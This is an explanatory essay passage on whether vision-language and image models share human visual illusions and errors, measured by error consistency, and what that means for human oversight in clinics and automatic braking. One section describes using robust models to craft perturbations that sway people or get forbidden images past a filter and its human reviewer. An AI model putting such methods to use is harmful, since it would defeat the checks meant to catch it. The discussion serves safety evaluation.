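direction = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side
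```

A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5, because reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.81 on the neutral question and 0.85 when the prompt stated the truth. Haiku without thinking scored 0.54 and 0.55, close to 0.5, so its 71% is weak evidence of illusions.

Sonnet's choices followed the inducers every time for the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and simultaneous-contrast figures, but never for the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. The Ponzo illusion is also famous, so fame alone doesn't explain the pattern. However, the Ponzo drawing may not produce the illusion in people. Watanabe did not test the images on people, and Shinozaki and colleagues dropped their own Ponzo figure because only 28.9% of participants saw the lines as unequal.

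When Sonnet was given the false statement with figures that had no inducers, it usually chose the side that the statement favoured. But on the illusions, more than 80% of its answers that named a side went against the statement and towards the illusion.

Some of the models' answers clearly came from recognising the figure. When the notched discs of a Kanizsa triangle faced outwards, which removes the illusory triangle for people, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for this version than for the real illusion. The models also reported motion in versions of the Ouchi figure that should look still.

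### Vision or answering

In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture without the question, so its features are the same for all eight versions. If Claude works this way, the wording must change the answer from "same" to "top" after the encoder has processed the picture.

There could still be an illusion in the encoder. People who know the Müller-Lyer illusion also change their answer depending on the question, although they see the lines as unequal both times. A model could do the same because its encoder exaggerates one line, or because it has learned how people describe the figure. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

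Reversing the inducers also doesn't show whether a model misperceives length or applies a learned rule. A model could use vision to find the line with outward fins, then answer from a learned rule that such lines look longer, without misperceiving the length.

The near-perfect answers about physical fact are also less informative than they seem. Watanabe put the real 10% differences only in figures without inducers. The lines were equal in every Müller-Lyer image with fins, so a model that had learned that such lines are always equal would have answered correctly without comparing them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 did well on the original illusions but failed on the altered ones.

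A stronger test would keep the fins, change the real lengths in small steps and ask the model which line is actually longer. If the encoder exaggerates the line with outward fins by 5%, the model should judge the lines equal when the other line is about 5% longer, and reversing the fins should reverse which line has to be longer. A memorised answer of "equal" would produce no such shift. Where researchers can access a model's internal activity, they could also fit a decoder for length directly to the encoder's features, as they have done for position in networks without language.

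### Robust image encoders

None of these illusion studies reports results for a robust image encoder, so it remains untested whether robust training makes a vision-language model's illusions more like people's.

Vision-language models with adversarially robust image encoders already exist. *Robust CLIP* (2024) used adversarial training to make CLIP's image encoder more robust for use in such models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) put robust encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and tested it on captioning photographs and answering questions about them. Under an attack of 4/255, LLaVA's captioning score on one standard dataset fell from 121.3 to 12.9 with an ordinary CLIP encoder and from 106.8 to 60.7 with a robust one.

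The robust encoder started with a lower score, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests with naturally difficult images. A comparison on illusions would have to account for this, because a model whose robust encoder represented lengths less precisely would make more mistakes on the Müller-Lyer figure even if the illusion were no stronger. Reversing the fins would help separate the two causes, since only errors caused by the illusion should switch sides.

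## Should a vision system be trusted more if it fails as people do?

A system that makes human-like mistakes may be easier to oversee, because people can guess where it will go wrong. But a person who checks such a system will also overlook many of its mistakes. Which effect matters more depends on how closely the system's mistakes match people's, and on the person's role.

### Counting shared mistakes

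Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare networks with people. Two observers agree on an image if both label it correctly or both label it wrongly, even if their wrong labels differ. Error consistency, or kappa, is the agreement beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

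expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two accuracies. The correction matters because accurate observers agree on most images whatever mistakes they make. If each is right 95% of the time and they never err on the same image, they still agree on 90% of the images. Expected agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. A kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same images.

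Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa more intuitively. For two equally accurate observers, kappa is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap, if it answered the rest independently.

A low kappa does not always mean that a machine makes mistakes people avoid, because a difference in accuracy can also lower kappa. Suppose a person misclassifies 10% of images and a machine misclassifies 1%, all of which the person also gets wrong. Kappa is then only (0.91 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892) ≈ 0.17. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* attributes part of the low agreement between people and networks in earlier work to such differences in accuracy.

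In 2020, the gap was very large. One of the tests used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another:

| Pair of observers | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections, and at the time it led a benchmark of similarity to the primate visual system. It still made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50.

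*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Ninety people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each. By then, the best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, but they still made mistakes on different pictures than people did. More accurate models made more human-like mistakes on only five of the 17 sets, including the sketches and silhouettes.

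Five of the 52 models were ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training. On the sketches, their mistakes resembled those of other networks much more than those of people. More adversarial training made the models rely more on shape than on texture, as people do, but also made them worse at handling random distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

### Where models stand now

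Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used the same 17 sets of pictures. They compared people with Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier, and with an open version of CLIP:

| Observer | Average kappa with people | Choices by shape when shape and texture conflict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
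| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures filtered to maximise kappa | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

Imagen held the previous record, and other researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures for OpenCLIP without retraining it, its kappa rose above Imagen's. They tuned the filter in the last row of the table on the same pictures they used to test it, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

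Kappa changes when the pictures are harder or chosen differently. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people on its newer test. The top of that range doesn't show human-level agreement, because the human figure of 0.43 comes from different pictures.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and tested 31 models. Convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did when distortions were mild, but less so when they were severe. Models trained on both images and text did well in both cases, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

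Small differences between models deserve little weight. When Klein and colleagues calculated margins of error for earlier results, the gap between people and machines held up, but many differences between models were not statistically significant. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of observers can span about 0.2.

These newer comparisons contain little about robust models. Xu and colleagues list no robust models among their 31. The best recent evidence comes from Reznik and colleagues, whose robust classifiers predicted human answers better than chance but worse than other people did.

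In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked whether more human-like models resist attacks better. They compared the robust accuracy of 144 models with their scores on 105 benchmarks, which measure similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behaviour, or performance on practical tasks. The average behavioural score explained about 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget and almost none at the two larger ones. Behavioural benchmarks, which include error consistency, often correlated negatively with robustness at those larger budgets.

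Some individual benchmarks did better, particularly those that measure a preference for shape or human-like processing of texture. These are useful leads, but the researchers calculated 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three budgets), and about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The largest budget was also only one brightness step, while the ImageNet leaderboard allows four.

A large study led by Biyu He of New York University, published in *iScience* on September 17, 2026, also examined shape. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the team separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects such as cats, cars and corn on the cob. When only the overall shape was useful, all of the more than 200 networks tested did worse than people. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*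 (2026) also reports that people rely heavily on shape while networks lean towards texture.

Voss describes the gap as structural rather than a matter of data, but also reports that the paper's leading explanation is training on photographs in which texture reliably predicts the label. If that is right, different training pictures might narrow the gap. The 2021 results suggest that adversarial training might help too, though a stronger preference for shape doesn't mean a model can recognise objects from shape alone.

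### Why human-like failures might help

Xu and colleagues argue that a model with human-like errors is more predictable, and that people will find its failures more acceptable because they reflect familiar limits of perception. Yang and colleagues also want vision systems to fail in ways that people can predict, explain and control. For example, anyone can see that a foggy photograph is hard to interpret, so an operator could slow a vehicle down or switch to radar. An operator gets no such warning when an invisible change to a clear photograph causes the mistake.

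Some evidence suggests that people and models are misled in the same way. Xu and colleagues found that mild distortions often led several people to the same wrong label, and that models sometimes chose it too. But they did not test whether people can predict a model's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone's participants could guess machine labels better than chance, though usually not when the alternatives were tempting. A direct test would take two equally accurate models, one with high kappa and one with low, and ask people to predict which pictures each will get wrong.

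Xu and colleagues think that models with human-like errors probably use the features that make human vision stable. Human accuracy tends to fall gradually as pictures get worse, whereas models can do very well with one distortion and very badly with another. If Xu and colleagues are right, a model with human-like errors should also cope better with conditions that nobody has tested.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann are more cautious, regarding similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for two observers to be using the same strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can produce the same list every time through different steps. A low kappa between equally accurate observers is therefore good evidence that they use different strategies, but a high kappa is weaker evidence that they use the same one.

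The third argument is that some illusions are by-products of useful inference. In Communications of the ACM, Lana Sinapayen suggests that PredNet's illusions support the theory that the brain interprets what it sees by making predictions from similar past scenes. The article adds that being quick to detect motion could help someone notice a dangerous animal, even if still objects sometimes seem to move. Yang and colleagues note that Mach bands, an illusion that exaggerates the contrast where two shades of grey meet, can help radiologists notice faint differences between tissues.

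This is a good reason not to treat every illusion as a defect, but a weaker reason to require that vision systems have illusions, because a program can enhance an edge to find a lesion and still keep the original brightness values for measurement.

### The mistakes a checker will miss

Suppose that a person and a machine each err on 10% of images, and the person labels every image without seeing the machine's answer. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. With a kappa of 0.5, observed agreement is 82% + 0.5 × 18% = 91%. They disagree on the other 9%, which splits evenly because they are equally accurate:

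| | Independent errors | Kappa of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Only the machine wrong | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the person wrong | 9% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |

If a machine and a person each get 1,000 of 10,000 images wrong and their errors are independent, they both get 100 of the same images wrong. At a kappa of 0.5, they share 550 errors. The person is therefore a much worse safeguard against the more human-like machine's mistakes, even though that machine is just as accurate.

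With these accuracies, the share of images that both get wrong is 1% + 9% × kappa. That would be about 4.9% at a kappa of 0.43, the average for two people in Wolff and colleagues' comparison, and about 3.5% at OpenCLIP's 0.28. So a model that errs less like a person can be a more useful second reader than another person of the same accuracy. However, these kappas come from people who saw the images only briefly, and they might be quite different for a specialist who studies a scan for several minutes.

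Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann similarly note that groups of networks work best when their members err independently. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a vision-language model reviewed its own list of the objects in a picture, it confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. A second model shared only some of the first one's tendency to err, so it was better at detecting false entries.

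The objection is strongest when there are only two possible answers. With more labels, the person and the machine may both be wrong but choose different labels, which can prompt a closer look. A checker may also have more time, a better image or other information, such as a patient's history. In that case, the errors people make at a glance poorly predict what the checker will miss.

Human-like errors can even help if the checker has time for only some of the images, because they are easier to locate. Suppose the machine again makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 images, and the checker can review 2,000. If the mistakes are unrelated to how hard an image looks, those 2,000 images will contain about 200 of them, and a checker who catches 90% will find 180. But if the mistakes are human-like, the 2,000 hardest-looking images might contain 800. These mistakes are harder for a person to notice, but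 even a checker who misses half of them will find 400.

### Matching people for the wrong reason

A developer who knows which illusions are in a test can train a model to reproduce them. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Kubota and co-authors trained convolutional networks on people's responses to illusions. The networks learned to imitate those responses closely, and in some cases showed stronger illusions than people did. Matching people's responses to a set of figures after such training is little evidence that a network will behave like a person on a road or in a hospital.

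If a network shares one illusion with people, that is also weak evidence that it shares others. Networks that reproduce some brightness illusions may have no motion illusions, and none of the seven networks in the motion aftereffect study came close to the human effect.

Testing with new figures and with controls that contain no illusion would guard against a system that only imitates people's mistakes. Testers can also use ordinary photographs, since people's mistakes are harder to imitate on thousands of unfamiliar pictures than on a few famous figures.

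Error consistency has a similar problem, because blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP's kappa without changing the network. Wolff and colleagues argue that the similarity is real. The eye and the early visual system also lose fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. A filter based directly on measurements of human contrast sensitivity raised kappa to 0.365, almost as much as the best blur.

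Blurring therefore makes sense for a model of human vision, but less sense for a working system, which has no reason to discard detail that people miss when they see a picture for a fifth of a second. Blurring the pictures lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, and its mistakes became more human-like partly because it made more of them.

### Tasks that need a ruler

In a system that measures things, an illusion is an error. A program with a size illusion of 5%, for example, might report a 20-millimetre tumour as 21 millimetres when the surrounding tissue makes it look larger. If the surroundings changed between two scans, a doctor could mistake the illusion for growth. A radiologist with the same illusion might find the result convincing.

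Yang and colleagues acknowledge that illusions can mislead people in serious situations, such as when a witness misjudges distance or lighting. They also point out that some tasks depend on how things look to people. Engineers use converging road markings to make drivers feel they are going faster, so they slow down. A system that shares the road with those drivers needs to interpret the markings as they do.

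A system can predict an illusion without making the same error. It could estimate both a car's true speed and the speed its driver is likely to perceive, just as a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can know that they are equal and also which one looks longer. The estimate of true speed should control the brakes, and the estimate of perceived speed should help predict what the driver will do.

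### Using a model's weaknesses against people

Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. warned that someone could use networks to make images that influence people. Robust models make this risk more serious. Perturbations made against ordinary models shifted people's choices by a few percentage points, while Gaziv et al. used a robust model to make people report a chosen animal about 60% of the time.

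Even small effects could matter with large audiences. If a shift from 50% to 52% carried over to a million choices between two advertisements, it would change 20,000 of them. But there is little reason to assume it would carry over fully, because the participants were comparing two nearly identical pictures, and people who already prefer one product should be harder to influence. The larger effects also changed which animal people saw, which is different from changing what they believe or want to buy.

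Shared weaknesses are a more direct danger when people check a system's decisions. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter and its human reviewer has to fool both. If the filter fails as people do, a perturbation designed to fool it is more likely to fool the reviewer too. A less human-like filter might be just as easy to fool, but the reviewer would be more likely to catch the picture.

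Avoiding human-like models in working systems would not stop attackers from using such models to influence people. Researchers have already published many robust models, and an attacker can use one of them whatever system a company or hospital has installed. These models' gradients also have good uses, such as helping novices learn to recognise skin lesions. A practical precaution is to test the machine and its human reviewer together, with attacks aimed at both.

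### What a usable criterion would specify

"Fails as people do" is too vague to be a safety requirement. Testers would have to specify the task and which people to compare the model with. A model could make the same mistakes as a layperson who glances at an X-ray but not those of a radiologist who studies it.

They would also have to decide how harmful each kind of error is. Kappa gives every shared mistake the same weight, so missing a tumour counts the same as flagging healthy tissue. If a missed tumour is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a system with 5 misses and 500 false alarms does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. One with 10 misses and 100 false alarms does as much harm as 1,100, although it makes far fewer mistakes. Testers should therefore report misses and false alarms separately, along with how often people share each.

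The choice of pictures can decide the result of a comparison between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered human accuracy by 71 percentage points on average but machine accuracy by only 14. When researchers instead used a machine to select the pictures, the machine had a fairly large drop and people had a small one. Part of what had seemed to be a basic difference therefore came from choosing pictures at the limit of human recognition.

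A fair test would therefore include pictures difficult for people, pictures difficult for the model, and pictures designed to make their labels differ. It should also include a random sample of the pictures the system normally handles, to show how often the labels differ in practice. For measuring kappa, Klein and colleagues recommend pictures that people label correctly about half the time. On such pictures, a model's higher accuracy no longer lowers its kappa score.

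The score also needs a noise ceiling. On the pictures that Wolff and colleagues used, two people reach a kappa of 0.43 on average, while the best possible set of answers would reach 0.674. A model at 0.43 would be about as similar to people as another person is. Requiring 0.674 would demand the best possible prediction of people's mistakes, which only a model with about 67% accuracy could achieve. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible kappa approaches zero.

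Human-likeness should therefore not replace accuracy. In the earlier example, the machine that errs on 1% of images, all of which the person also gets wrong, has a kappa of 0.17. A machine that errs on 10% could score 0.5, but that is no reason to prefer it. A sensible rule would set a minimum accuracy first and use human-likeness only to choose between systems that meet it, and only if the task gives a reason to want human-likeness. Reznik and colleagues likewise recommend treating robustness and agreement with people as separate properties.

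### A screening clinic and an automatic brake

Consider a clinic where a radiologist and a machine each examine every scan, and a patient returns for more tests if either reports a tumour. Among 100 patients with tumours, the radiologist misses 10. The clinic can choose between two machines:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours the machine misses | 10 | 20 |
| How its misses relate to the radiologist's | Kappa of 0.5 | Independent |
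| Tumours that both miss, on average | 5.5 | 2 |

Machine B misses twice as many tumours as the other machine when each works alone, but the clinic misses fewer than half as many when its radiologist uses B. If the two machines cause similar numbers of false alarms, B is the better choice for this clinic because its mistakes differ from the radiologist's. The clinic should also measure the combined result directly, because seeing the machine's answer may change the radiologist's.

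The decision could change if the radiologist had time for only a fifth of the scans. The clinic would then need to pick out the scans most likely to contain a machine error, and predictable failures would make that easier. If the machine could reliably estimate its own uncertainty, the clinic could use that estimate instead, and the machine would not need to make the same kinds of errors as people.

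An automatic emergency brake must act before anyone can check the image. Suppose one system misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and an attentive driver would have missed every one of those too. Another misses 1 in 2,000, but some of those are in plain view. If both systems brake needlessly at the same rate, the second is safer, even though its failures will seem harder to excuse.

This comparison depends on how well the tests cover the conditions the system will meet. If the system misses a pedestrian in plain view, it may be relying on something fragile, such as the texture of clothing, and may miss many more people in untested conditions. Engineers should investigate such failures first. The global-shape study gives them a reason to test silhouettes and partly hidden figures too, although it used pictures of objects such as cats and corn. If the new tests reveal a higher rate of misses, the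 estimate of 1 in 2,000 was too optimistic. Otherwise, the system's unfamiliar way of failing is no reason to choose the other system, which misses twice as many people.
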